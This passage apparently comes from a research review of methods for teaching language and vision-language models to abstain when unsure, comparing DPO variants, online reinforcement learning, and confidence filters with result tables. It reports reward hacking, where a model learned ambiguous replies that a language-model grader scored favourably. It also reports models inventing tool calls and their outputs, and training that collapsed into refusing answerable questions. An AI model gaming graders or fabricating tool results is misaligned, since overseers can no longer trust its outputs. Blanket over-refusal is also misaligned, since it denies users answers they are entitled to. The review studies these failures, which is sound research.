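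Song, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Delineating Knowledge Boundaries for Honest Large Vision-Language Models*, isolated the case where the image is clear but the model lacks the knowledge. They used a stronger model to discard blurred images, vague answers and questions that needed only reading or simple perception. They then sampled ten answers to each question from LLaVA-1.5 and counted the question as known if at least seven were right. They built the pairs using Cheng and colleagues' recipe, except that the rejected answer to an unknown question was the wrong answer the model was most confident in.

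They first fine-tuned the model on 20,000 examples, then compared DPO with two methods that don't use a reference model, contrastive preference optimization (CPO) and odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO). The table gives the 7B results with a plain prompt and with a two-example prompt that invites abstention. Justified abstentions could reach at most 40%, the share of unknown questions in the test.

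| Training | Plain prompt: correct | Plain prompt: justified abstentions | Prompt with examples: correct | Prompt with examples: justified abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 1.8% | 45.5% | 12.4% |
| Fine-tuning | 34.4% | 32.7% | 27.6% | 36.8% |
| DPO | 51.9% | 5.5% | 45.3% | 17.8% |
| CPO | 44.4% | 13.9% | 42.8% | 24.5% |
| ORPO | 45.9% | 14.1% | 40.0% | 26.5% |

The paper's main result, a rise in the combined total from 57.9% to 67.3%, comes from CPO with the examples in the prompt. DPO kept the most correct answers among the trained models but undid nearly all the caution from fine-tuning. With a plain prompt, justified abstentions fell from 32.7% to 5.5%. The mix of pairs may be one reason. If 60% of the pairs came from known questions, matching their share of the data, the abstention sentence was the rejected response more often than the chosen one. CPO and ORPO, which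 also train the model directly on the chosen responses, much as the supervised term does in Divide-Then-Align, kept more of the abstentions.

The best-scoring method depends on the prompt. With a plain prompt, fine-tuning has the highest combined total, at 67.1%, ahead of ORPO at 60.0%. With the examples, CPO leads. The ranking also changes for the 13B model, where fine-tuning is ahead with the plain prompt and ORPO is ahead with the examples.

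Song and colleagues also tested the models on medical images, where CPO had a "truthful" rate of 93.9%. On that test, they counted every abstention as truthful and every answer as false, reasoning that the base model lacks medical expertise. The result therefore shows that the model became cautious about medical images, but not whether it abstained on the right ones.

### Is the abstention based on the image?

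Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026), in *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, asked whether a rise in abstention means that a model has detected what is missing. They used 900 questions that the accompanying image can't settle, some because they rest on a false premise and others because they are too vague or ask for an opinion. They trained three newer models with fine-tuning, DPO, ORPO and SimPO, another method without a reference model. The table shows how often each model abstained. The "instruction" column gives the original model's rate when prompted to decline if the image lacked enough evidence.

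| Model | Original | Original with instruction | Fine-tuning | DPO | ORPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B | 13.9% | 40.9% | 87.7% | 40.4% | 83.9% | 20.0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 26.6% | 65.4% | 90.3% | 31.1% | 87.3% | 27.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 34.7% | 65.0% | 94.9% | 88.7% | 94.2% | 38.9% |

DPO raised abstention by 54 points on Qwen2.5-VL-7B but by less than five on InternVL3-8B, where one sentence in the prompt raised it far more. DPO's effect on one vision-language model is therefore weak evidence of its effect on another.

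After DPO, 24.1% of Qwen's replies used the language of declining but also attempted an answer, up from 2.4%. For InternVL3-2B, the figure reached 33.2% after ORPO. These replies still give the user an unsupported claim, and a program that searches for phrases like "I can't determine" would count them as abstentions. Even when Suresh and colleagues left them out, DPO still raised Qwen's abstention rate by 51 points.

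When the models declined to answer, they nearly always gave the right kind of reason. After DPO, Qwen cited insufficient visual evidence in 86.0% of all its replies, declined without a clear reason in 2.7%, and never cited safety. But a model trained on such explanations could learn to repeat them without checking the image.

To check whether training had simply made the models unhelpful, Suresh and colleagues asked each one to explain what was in 176 images. None of the trained models declined. Their accuracy on a 650-question part of MMMU changed by at most about two points, which is within the range of chance. InBoL, by contrast, lowered LLaVA's MMMU accuracy by 15 points. The two studies used different models and taught them different things. InBoL also taught abstention on questions the model lacked the ability to answer, and MMMU has many of those. Suresh and colleagues' test was about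 images that lacked the necessary evidence.

Describing an image is much easier than deciding whether it answers a particular question, so these checks rule out only blanket abstention. A better test would ask the same question about two similar images, only one of which contains the answer, as the legal study did with documents. Suresh and colleagues acknowledge that they had no matched answerable questions, so their results can't distinguish a model that has learned to abstain on certain kinds of question from one that bases its decision on the image.

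Results from InBoL hint that models have information about why they can't answer a question. A small classifier trained on LLaVA's internal activations could identify, with what Wang and colleagues describe as high accuracy, whether a question was unknown because the image lacked the information or because the model did. The model's abstentions don't reflect this distinction, though it would be useful to people, since someone who learns that the photo is the problem can take another one.

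### Missing tools

A model that acts through tools can make up a tool as well as an answer. For example, if it is asked for the current time in a town and has no clock, it may pretend to call a time-checking tool and report the result. Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Trap*, built a test for this from 296 tools and requests that the model could fulfil only with the matching tool. The test has two versions, one where the model has no tools and one where it has only an irrelevant tool, such as a calculator for a weather question. The right response in either case is to admit that it can't fulfil the request.

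Reinforcement learning made false tool use much more common. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct falsely used a tool in 34.8% of cases when it had no tools and 54.7% when it had an irrelevant one. After training to reason before calling tools, the rates were 90.2% and 100%. Training on the same tasks without the reasoning step raised them only to 41.4% and 63.6%.

Yin and colleagues then tried to repair the reasoning model with DPO. When the necessary tool was missing, the chosen response admitted this and the rejected one invented the tool and its output. When the tool was available, the chosen response called it correctly and the rejected one was an evasive refusal. This second kind of pair has the same purpose as ranking a correct answer above "I don't know". The reward in the table measures how well the model completes tool-using tasks.

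| Version of the model | False use, no tools | False use, irrelevant tool | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| After reinforcement learning | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |
| With an added instruction | 87.5% | 98.9% | 0.44 |
| With DPO | 55.8% | 71.4% | 0.34 |

Instructing the model not to use any tool it hadn't been given barely helped. DPO cut false tool use substantially but erased nearly half of the gain in task reward from reinforcement learning. Even after DPO, the model used tools falsely more often than the original model did.

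DPO still had some value, because the repaired model also did more of its tasks than the original. Suppose a developer sent each request at random to either the original or the reasoning model, in proportions that gave an average reward of 0.34. False use would then be about 64% with no tools and 78% with an irrelevant one. DPO's rates were about seven or eight points lower. It improved the model's judgement a little and otherwise traded one kind of failure for another.

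Yin and colleagues conclude that reducing false tool use unavoidably makes the model less useful, but one DPO result on one model is too little evidence for that. The mix of pairs, the value of $\beta$ and the stopping point all affect how cautious DPO makes a model, and a different balance between the two kinds of pair might have kept more of the reward. They cite *Reducing Tool Hallucination via Reliability Alignment*, a 2024 paper by Hongshen Xu and colleagues, as an early attempt to reduce the problem without losing capability, but don't test its method.

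The size of the problem also depends on the model. With reasoning off, Qwen3-8B invented a tool in only 4.1% of cases when it had none, but it wrongly used a tool in 36.2% of cases when it had an irrelevant one. Turning reasoning on raised these rates to 5.4% and 56.8%. Having any tool available seems to make the model much more likely to use one.

### Different meanings of "unknown"

These studies all reward abstention on unknown questions, but they define "unknown" differently.

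| Study | When the model should abstain | Does the label depend on the model's samples? |
|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | fewer than ten of ten samples are right and the passages lack the answer | partly |
| Maniyar and colleagues | the document is unrelated to the question | no |
| Wang and colleagues | at most 20% of samples are right, or the image lacks the information | partly |
| Song and colleagues | fewer than seven of ten samples are right, although the image is clear | yes |
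| Suresh and colleagues | the image can't settle the question | no |
| Yin and colleagues | the necessary tool is missing | no |

The last column matters for anyone who wants to reuse the training data. Developers have to make new sample-based labels for each model. Labels for whether a passage contains an answer or a prompt includes a tool don't depend on the model, so developers can share them between models, and people can check them. Developers may still need new rejected responses for each model, since different models make different mistakes.

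When labels depend on outside evidence, a developer can also make cleaner pairs by removing a document or tool, keeping the question the same, and reversing the ranking. Removing a single fact from a model's memory is harder. Such pairs may partly explain the legal study's clear results, although its random documents also made the task easier.

A model trained only on labels about outside evidence may not learn to abstain when it is likely to misuse that evidence. It can misread the right document or call the right tool with the wrong input. In Divide-Then-Align, the Llama 2 7B model correctly answered only 52.8% of the questions whose answers were in the passages but not in its memory. The pairs for that group always rank an abstention below the reference answer, even when the model can't find the answer in the passage. A developer could instead sample several answers with the passages in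 the prompt and label each question by how often the whole system gets it right. The labels would again be specific to the model, but they would measure how likely the answer is to be correct, which is what the user cares about.

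## Do fixed pairs fall behind training on fresh samples?

A label based on a model's own answers describes the model at the time it gave them. Training changes the model, but ordinary DPO uses the same pairs throughout. By the end of training, the model may know the answers to questions that the pairs train it to decline, and it may no longer give the wrong answers that the pairs mark as rejected.

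Training can greatly change how many questions a model answers correctly. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on 19,200 questions from Natural Questions and rewarded only correct answers. The share it got right rose from 38.7% to 56.3%. The original model had declined only 6.0% of the questions, so at least 11.6 points of the 17.6-point gain came from questions it had answered wrongly. It probably already got some of these right now and then. Even so, labels made before training would have understated what the trained model could do.

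Old samples can be a problem even when their labels are still right. If the model's wrong answer has changed from "Thorin Oakenshield" to "Balin", a pair that rejects "Thorin Oakenshield" does little to correct the new error.

### Rebuilding the pairs

Iterative DPO deals with both problems. After one round of training, the developer samples new answers from the trained model, builds new pairs and trains again. The developer can also refresh the samples more often. Online DPO does this the most, using answers from the current model for every update.

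In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied how often they refreshed the pairs with new samples. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on maths problems, pairing a random correct solution with a random wrong one. The original model scored 47.4% on the Math500 test. Training on fixed pairs raised the score to 53.7%, compared with 58.9% when new samples were drawn every 100 updates and 58.7% when they were drawn at every update. GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that compares a group of responses to one prompt, reached 58.1%.

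So the DPO loss did as well as GRPO once the samples were reasonably fresh, and refreshing them constantly did not help further. The gap between fixed pairs and fresh samples was larger on everyday chat requests, where AlpacaEval win rates were 53.2% with fixed pairs, 83.1% with online DPO and 75.2% with GRPO. These results show that old samples can hold DPO back, but neither task involved abstention, so they don't show how large the effect is when "I don't know" is one of the responses. Fresh samples also take more work, because the developer has to generate and grade answers again each time, as *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) points out.

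### Scoring each response against its group

Online training can also work without pairs. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) combined GRPO with the three-level reward of +1, 0 and −1. GRPO standardizes each response's reward within its group, and the result is called the response's advantage. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

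The table shows two invented groups of ten responses to the dwarf question, one from early in training and one from later, when the model is better at it.

| Response | Reward | Early: count | Early: advantage | Later: count | Later: advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Gimli" | +1 | 3 | +1.38 | 7 | +0.60 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 2 | +0.23 | 2 | −0.90 |
| "Thorin Oakenshield" | −1 | 5 | −0.92 | 1 | −2.41 |

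The early group's average reward is −0.2, so an abstention is slightly better than average and becomes more likely. The later group's average is +0.6, so the same abstention becomes less likely. An abstention becomes more likely whenever wrong answers outnumber right ones in the group, which applies the answering threshold of one half to the model's current ability. A fixed pair that ranks the abstention above "Thorin Oakenshield" does not change direction as the model improves.

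### Online training against DPO

Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a set of questions that each come with up to 50 web pages. They tested it on CRAG, Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MuSiQue, which, like HotpotQA, has questions that take several steps to answer. Every prompt contained retrieved documents and an instruction to say "I don't know" if unsure. The table gives averages over the four tests.

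| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% | −16.4 |
| DPO | 41.0% | 51.1% | 7.9% | −10.1 |
| Iterative DPO, round 1 | 44.3% | 48.7% | 7.0% | −4.4 |
| Iterative DPO, round 2 | 45.6% | 45.7% | 8.7% | −0.1 |
| Iterative DPO, round 3 | 44.3% | 31.7% | 24.0% | 12.6 |
| Iterative DPO, round 4 | 40.8% | 42.8% | 16.4% | −2.0 |
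| Knowledge feedback | 37.0% | 35.4% | 27.6% | 1.6 |
| Online, three-level reward | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% | 25.6 |

Online training and the third round of iterative DPO gave almost the same share of correct answers. Online training was ahead because it replaced another 13 percentage points of errors with abstentions. With a reward that treated abstentions as errors, online training answered 52.2% of questions correctly and 47.7% incorrectly. Compared with that run, the three-level reward lost about 0.27 correct answers for each error it avoided.

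The fourth round of iterative DPO undid much of the third round's gains. Wei and colleagues suggest that repeated offline training can't balance exploring new responses against exploiting known ones, but they don't test this. A developer would need held-out questions to know when to stop training.

### Was the comparison fair to DPO?

The DPO runs used the same base model and training questions as the online run, but their pairs encoded different preferences. Wei and colleagues sampled 256 answers to each question and ranked "I don't know" above a wrong answer only if none of the 256 was right. For every other question, they ranked a correct answer above a wrong one, so no pair ranked a correct answer above an abstention.

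That is an extremely lenient labelling threshold. A question that the model gets right 1% of the time produces at least one correct answer in 256 tries about 92% of the time, since $1 - 0.99^{256} \approx 0.92$. The pairs then train the model to answer that question, while the three-level reward favours abstaining on anything below 50%. Unsurprisingly, then, DPO left the abstention rate at about 8%. The missing pairs between correct answers and abstentions probably mattered less here, because they are meant to prevent over-abstention and this model seldom abstained.

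The rounds of iterative DPO are a better test of fresh samples, because they all used the same rules for building pairs. The score rose by almost 23 points between the original DPO run and the third round. But each round also added training, and separating the two effects would require a run that made several passes over the original pairs.

Wei and colleagues tested old labels within online training. In one version of the three-level reward, if none of the 256 samples for a question was correct, the model earned +1 for abstaining and −1 for any other response. The average score fell from 25.6 to 23.2, which they attribute to the labels staying fixed as the model learns. The drop is small, so outdated labels alone are unlikely to explain the gap of almost 36 points between DPO and online training.

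Gao and colleagues used a fuller set of pairs, comparing correct answers, abstentions and errors, but DPO still did badly. On Natural Questions without documents, their DPO version of knowledge feedback got 28.7% right and 40.6% wrong, while online training with the three-level reward got 34.9% right and 11.5% wrong. Compared with the original model, DPO lost about 0.68 correct answers per error avoided, hardly better than the 0.70 expected from random abstention. With Qwen2.5-7B the choice was less clear, because DPO's rate of correct answers was 13 points higher than online training's, but its error rate was 27 points higher.

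Other comparisons provide little evidence about abstention pairs. In *KnowRL*, Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025) found that DPO cut one reasoning model's abstentions on SimpleQA from 20.3% to 8.0% and raised its errors. Their chosen responses were correct answers from a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, and their rejected ones were the trained model's own errors, so the pairs contained no abstentions.

### How much should an abstention earn?

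Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining. The table shows the results on CRAG, with the answering threshold that each reward implies.

| Reward for abstaining | Implied threshold | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

They recommend a reward of zero for abstaining, which gives the best result on correct answers minus wrong ones. That measure also values an abstention at zero, so it favours the matching reward. For a user who thinks an abstention is worth half a correct answer, the model trained with +0.5 scores slightly higher than the one trained with zero, at 51.6 against 49.2. The case against a negative reward is stronger, because even for a user who counts an abstention as minus half a point, the model trained with zero scores 25.2 and the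 one trained with −0.5 scores 23.1.

Smaller models can be much more sensitive to the reward. When *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* raised it from −0.5 to 0.3 on medical multiple-choice questions, the 2-billion-parameter Granite model went from almost never abstaining to always abstaining. At a reward of 0.3, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model abstained on 41.0% of the questions.

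In KnowRL, Ren and colleagues tested what happens when abstaining earns no more than an error. Their normal reward gives 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for an abstention and −1 for an error, plus points for correct formatting and for facts in the reasoning that Wikipedia supports. They changed the reward for abstaining from +1 to −1 and trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Abstentions rose at first, then fell as errors increased. On 300 SimpleQA questions, the final model abstained on 20.3% and got 78.7% wrong, about the same as before training. With the normal reward, it abstained on 40.7% and got 57.7% wrong.

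Ren and colleagues conclude that abstaining must earn a positive reward to keep the model from going back to guessing, but their results suggest that it only has to earn more than an error. With TruthRL's three-level reward, which gives zero for abstaining, the same model abstained on 37.7% of the questions and got 61.0% wrong. With 300 questions, the difference from the positive-reward results could easily be chance.

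All these models still answered far too often. With the normal KnowRL reward, the model attempted 59% of the questions but got fewer than 2% of all questions right. The correctness reward alone favors answering only when the chance of being right is above two thirds, so a model that followed it would have declined nearly every question.

### Learned or fixed rewards?

*Rejection Improves Reliability* found in 2024 that a learned reward model worked better on arithmetic than a fixed three-level reward. The learned reward also did better on GSM8K, where the model trained with it got 17.0% of problems right, compared with 8.6% for the model trained with the fixed reward. Both models got 40.4% wrong. The GSM8K result is weak evidence, because only the learned-reward run trained on GSM8K prompts.

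TruthRL found the opposite. Wei and colleagues compared their fixed reward to knowledge feedback on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, with and without documents. The fixed reward scored higher in all four comparisons, by 10.5 to 28.3 points.

Bad grading can ruin a fixed reward. When Wei and colleagues replaced their grader, Llama 3.3 70B, with simple rules for matching text, the trained model scored −3.6 on CRAG. It got 3.6% of the questions wrong, almost none right, and abstained on the rest. The arithmetic of the reward shows why this can happen. If the grader rejects a share $m$ of right answers, an answer with probability $p$ of being right earns +1 only with probability $p(1-m)$. Answering beats abstaining when

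$$p > \frac{1}{2(1-m)}$$

A grader that marks one in five right answers wrong raises the threshold for answering from 0.5 to 0.625. One that marks half of them wrong raises it to 1, so answering is never better than saying "I don't know".

The fixed reward in *Rejection Improves Reliability* also relied on simple rules, but a program can check a number more easily than a name or a phrase. That model still answered 60% of the arithmetic questions. Poor grading may have contributed to the result, but it probably isn't the main cause.

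The 2024 experiment also used a different model, Llama 2 7B. Model size is unlikely to explain the difference in results, because the fixed reward also worked on two models with 3 billion parameters, raising their CRAG scores from about 2 to 27 and from about 0 to 22.

The algorithm is a more promising explanation. A learned reward for abstaining can depend on the question, while a fixed one is always 0. The 2024 run used PPO, which relies on a second network's prediction of the expected reward to judge whether answering would have been better. That prediction may have been poor after so little training. GRPO instead compares several sampled responses to the same question, so a fixed reward no longer has this disadvantage.

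No experiment has varied the grader, the model and the algorithm separately, and each paper's own method did best in its comparison. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* warns against using TruthRL's gains as a benchmark for runs with other data and settings. The newer results are still the better guide for a developer with reference answers and a reliable grader, because they cover two model families and several tests. Without reference answers, there is nothing to check responses against for a fixed reward, so a learned reward may be the only choice.

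When Gao and colleagues used a language model to grade responses as correct, wrong or abstaining, the model being trained began to write ambiguous replies that could pass as either an answer or an abstention. The grader could mark such a reply correct if it contained the right answer and treat it as an abstention otherwise. Gao and colleagues solved this by first searching for phrases such as "I don't know" and sending only the remaining responses to the grader.

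### When no response abstains

Online training can reward an abstention only if the model produces one. If every response in a group is an answer, GRPO only compares right answers with wrong ones, so the model learns nothing about abstaining. If all the answers are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group, even though this is when abstaining is most appropriate.

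As with best-of-ten selection, a model that rarely abstains will seldom produce an abstention to train on. If it abstains 2% of the time, only about 15% of groups of eight samples will contain an abstention. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* reports this problem on open-ended questions, where its base model said "I don't know" too rarely to learn it through reinforcement learning. DPO has an advantage here because a developer can write an abstention into a pair even if the model never produced one. Online training needs a warm-up or a prompt that invites abstention.

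How often a model abstains also depends on the mix of training questions. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) trained models that search for information. When 10% of the training questions were unanswerable, the models abstained on 6.0% of test questions. At 20%, they abstained on 29.3%, and correct answers fell from 48.3% to 42.5%. Gao and colleagues found that a model trained on questions it already got right about 90% of the time hardly abstained, even with a reward designed to teach abstention.

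### Collapse into abstention

A model can also fail in the opposite way, by no longer answering. Gao and colleagues found that the three-level reward made abstentions rise quickly early in training while correct answers fell. In their runs with batches of 64 questions, the model soon abstained on everything. When that happens, every response in a group gets the same reward, so the model stops learning.

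They traced this to groups that contain only errors and abstentions. Early on, these were the most common of the groups that affect abstention. An abstention in such a group always has a positive advantage, so the model learns to abstain before it has had a chance to find the right answers.

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain why the KL penalty doesn't prevent this. Suppose the model answers with probability $P = \sigma(v)$, where $v$ is the log-odds of answering and $v_0$ is its value in the reference model. If $m$ is the expected score of answering, the training signal on $v$ is

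$$P(1-P)\,\big[m - \beta(v - v_0)\big]$$

The first term in the brackets comes from the reward and the second from the KL penalty. The factor $P(1-P)$ multiplies both, and it is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time. As answers become rare, the reward for good ones and the pull back towards the reference model both weaken.

This matters because questions share the same parameters, so the model can't adjust each one separately. If it could, $v$ would rise on every question worth answering. Instead, if answering loses points on average, the push towards abstention spreads to questions that the model would get right. Within ten training steps, the 1.5-billion-parameter model in the tests had stopped answering questions it could still solve. The average reward rises towards zero throughout, so the training curve looks like progress, and a developer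 has to watch coverage to notice the collapse.

In the two runs in *Honesty Is a Race* where the model stopped answering, it even declined every problem that the original model had solved in all eight attempts.

Collapse isn't inevitable. Che and colleagues saw a 7-billion-parameter model eventually start answering again, though in a single run. Wei and colleagues also used batches of 64, and their models kept answering, even without documents. One difference is that Wei's models reasoned before answering, while Gao and colleagues limited responses on factual questions to 64 tokens and allowed no reasoning.

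### A reward that follows the model

Gao and colleagues' method, KARL, sets the reward for abstaining separately for each group of eight responses. An abstention earns −1, the same as an error, if at least one of the eight is correct, and +1 if none is. The label for a question is therefore always up to date. *REIN* (2026) uses the same test to decide whether the model can answer a question.

Training has two stages. In the first, half the questions use the new rule. Only correct answers are rewarded on the other half, so groups there that contain only errors and abstentions have no effect. In the second, every question uses the new rule. The table shows results on Natural Questions.

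| Model and training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% | −16.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, only correct answers rewarded | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0.0% | 12.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, three-level reward | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% | 23.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% | 26.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 23.0% | 44.5% | 32.5% | −21.5 |
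| Qwen2.5-7B, only correct answers rewarded | 37.0% | 63.0% | 0.0% | −26.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, three-level reward | 11.9% | 5.1% | 83.0% | 6.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, KARL | 26.3% | 24.2% | 49.5% | 2.1 |

Both models gave more correct answers after training with KARL than with the three-level reward or before training. Gao and colleagues report a large improvement on Qwen because they use the reliability score from *Rejection Improves Reliability*, which penalizes a model for abstaining on more than half the questions. The three-level reward scores higher on Qwen when wrong answers are subtracted from correct ones. KARL's advantage was clearer on biomedical questions unlike the training data. Llama got 57.7% right and 9.5% wrong with KARL, compared with 39.0% right and 4.0% wrong with the three-level reward.

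The two stages serve different purposes. Without the second stage, Llama got 50.6% of Natural Questions right but 31.4% wrong. When the first stage rewarded only correct answers on all the questions, the model stopped abstaining, and the second stage couldn't reverse this because it had no abstentions to reward.

The new rule also changes the answering threshold. Suppose the other seven responses in a group are all answers, each with probability $p$ of being right. An eighth answer has an expected reward of $2p-1$. An abstention earns +1 only if all seven answers are wrong, so its expected reward is $2(1-p)^7 - 1$. Answering is better when $p > (1-p)^7$, which means $p$ above about 20%. This threshold is approximate because of GRPO's rescaling and abstentions elsewhere in the group, but it is well below the 50% threshold of the three-level reward.

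*TIAR* (2026) also makes the reward for abstaining depend on the group, but this strengthens the signal without, in principle, making the model more or less cautious. If a share $\hat p$ of the attempts succeeds, an abstention earns $1 - 2\hat p$, while an answer still earns $2\hat p - 1$ on average. The two rewards are equal at a success rate of 50%, as before, and the gap between them doubles at every other rate.

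Some of KARL's gain in correct answers may therefore come from a lower threshold rather than from avoiding the collapse. A three-level reward that gives −0.5 for abstaining has a threshold of 25%, so it would be a closer comparison than the one Gao and colleagues used, which gives 0. KARL also still loses some correct answers by abstaining. It got 13.6 points fewer right than the Llama model that learned only from correct answers, and 27.0 points fewer wrong, so it lost about one correct answer for every two errors it avoided.

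## Would a separate check on the answers do as well?

Preference training builds the decision to abstain into the model, so making it more cautious usually means training it again. A simpler option is to estimate how likely each of the model's answers is to be right and withhold the doubtful ones. A developer can then change the threshold for answering without retraining. If this filter works as well as preference training, there is little reason to build preference pairs.

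### How a filter works

The model first answers the question without the option of abstaining. The system then gives the answer a confidence score. One common score, P(True), comes from showing the model its own answer and asking whether it is true. If $\ell_{\text{True}}$ and $\ell_{\text{False}}$ are the model's raw scores for "True" and "False" as the next word, then

$$z = \ell_{\text{True}} - \ell_{\text{False}}, \qquad p_{\text{raw}} = \sigma(z)$$

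This raw probability is often too high, so the developer calibrates it. The developer fits two numbers, $a_1$ and $a_0$, to a few hundred answers already marked right or wrong, so that $\hat p = \sigma(a_1 z + a_0)$ matches how often the answers are right. The system shows the answer if $\hat p$ is above the threshold and says "I don't know" otherwise.

Suppose the model answers "Thorin Oakenshield" with $z = 2$, which is a raw probability of 0.88. If calibration gives $a_1 = 0.5$ and $a_0 = -0.8$, then $\hat p = \sigma(0.2) \approx 0.55$. The filter shows the answer at a threshold of 0.5 and withholds it at 0.75. As long as $a_1$ is positive, calibration keeps the answers in the same order, so it can't correct a score that ranks wrong answers above right ones.

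### Simple filters on Llama 2

*Rejection Improves Reliability* compared its knowledge-feedback model with several filters applied to the original Llama 2 7B. The table gives coverage and answered accuracy. The "answer probability" filters use the probability the model assigned to its own answer, with a threshold chosen on 100 questions from the dataset named.

| Method | Arithmetic: coverage | Arithmetic: answered accuracy | GSM8K: coverage | GSM8K: answered accuracy |
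|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 95.5% | 37.8% | 98.4% | 25.0% |
| P(True) | 46.3% | 38.0% | 80.2% | 24.3% |
| Answer probability, arithmetic threshold | 82.3% | 45.8% | 98.8% | 24.0% |
| Answer probability, GSM8K threshold | 35.3% | 60.1% | 41.7% | 33.3% |
| Agreement among five samples | 58.0% | 65.3% | 43.0% | 46.7% |
| Knowledge feedback | 43.8% | 72.8% | 57.4% | 29.6% |

On the paper's reliability score, knowledge feedback beat every filter that needed only one sampled answer. It scored 56.5 on arithmetic and 41.5 on GSM8K, while the best of those filters scored 52.3 and 38.2. Checking agreement among samples scored higher, at 62.3 and 44.6, but took about ten times the computation.

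Some of these filters were very weak. P(True), for example, withheld more than half the arithmetic answers but did little better than withholding at random, since the remaining answers were hardly more accurate than before. Answer probability was more informative. Randomly mixing its two thresholds to match knowledge feedback's coverage would give about 24% correct answers on arithmetic, compared with 31.9% for the trained model, and 16.6% on GSM8K, compared with 17.0%. Training had a clear advantage on arithmetic, where it used 10,000 questions with known answers, and almost none on GSM8K, where it used no reference answers.

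### A filter that learns

A filter can also learn from labelled answers. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* tested this on Qwen3-14B. The researchers sampled four answers to each of 2,000 TriviaQA questions and trained a small add-on, the "selector", to predict which answers were right using only the question and the proposed answer. They compared the selector with a calibrated P(True) filter and with four versions of online reinforcement learning that put the threshold in the prompt.

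The table averages results at thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, which the reinforcement-learning runs did not train on. The score is points per 100 questions, with $1-t$ for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and $-t$ for an error.

| Method | TriviaQA: coverage | Errors among answers | Score | Natural Questions: coverage | Errors among answers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated filter | 20.2% | 23.0% | 2.42 | 10.7% | 63.6% | −3.08 |
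| Learned selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 4.25 | 9.5% | 43.0% | −1.20 |
| Best reinforcement-learning version | 27.6% | 22.1% | 0.91 | 10.0% | 48.5% | −2.25 |

Nearly all of the selector's extra coverage on TriviaQA came at the 0.85 threshold, where it showed 20.9% of the 2,000 answers and the calibrated filter showed two. At 0.65, both showed about 40%, but the selector's error rate was 16.2%, compared with 23.0% for the filter. Refitting the filter on the selector's 8,000 labelled answers didn't improve it, so the selector's advantage came from learning to judge answers better, which adjusting the old score couldn't do.

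The reinforcement-learning results are inconclusive. The versions grouped responses and used the thresholds differently, but no change gave a consistent gain over three training runs. The best version's coverage fell by only two points when the threshold rose from 0.65 to 0.85. About 78% of its answers were right, so it gained points at 0.65 and lost them at 0.85. These runs used 504 questions, about a quarter as many as the selector, and no preference pairs, so they are weak evidence about DPO.

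On Natural Questions, even the selector scored below a model that always abstains. The selector's calibration came from TriviaQA and didn't fit the harder questions. Strict grading also made the result look somewhat worse than it was. A review of 150 responses found 40 that the grading program had wrongly marked as errors. Correcting those raised the selector's score to −0.40, too close to zero to distinguish from always abstaining. The selector's advantage on TriviaQA hardly changed.

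### Better answers or better decisions?

Zhang and colleagues compared filters with abstention training at equal coverage. They applied the filters to both the original version of each model and a version trained by reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers. The filter in the table is a probe on the model's activations. The figures are error rates among the answers given, averaged over three models and three sets of factual questions.

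| Abstention training | Trained model | Filter on the original model | Filter on the accuracy-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |
| TruthRL, three-level reward | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |

Leaving the model alone and filtering its answers beat R-Tuning and UCPO but lost to TruthRL by more than four points. To find out why, Zhang and colleagues split the error rate into two parts. If $e_0$ is the original model's error rate and $C$ is coverage, then

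$$\text{error rate} = \frac{e_0}{C} - G - \frac{1-C}{C}\,D$$

$G$ is the net number of wrong answers that training turned into right ones, as a share of the questions answered, and $D$ is the share of abstentions that replaced wrong answers. In the invented example of 100 questions, the model starts with 50 errors and later abstains on 40 questions, 35 of which it had originally answered wrongly. With $G = 0$ and $D = 0.875$, the error rate is $0.833 - 0.583 = 25\%$. If training had also corrected a net three of the remaining errors, $G$ would be 0.05 and the error rate would be 20%.

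TruthRL was no better than a strong filter at choosing when to abstain. Its $D$ averaged 84.3%, while a filter on the original model using semantic entropy, which measures how much sampled answers differ in meaning, reached 84.6%. Filters using P(True) and answer probability reached only 74.8% and 59.5%. TruthRL made fewer errors because it answered better, with an average $G$ of about five percentage points.

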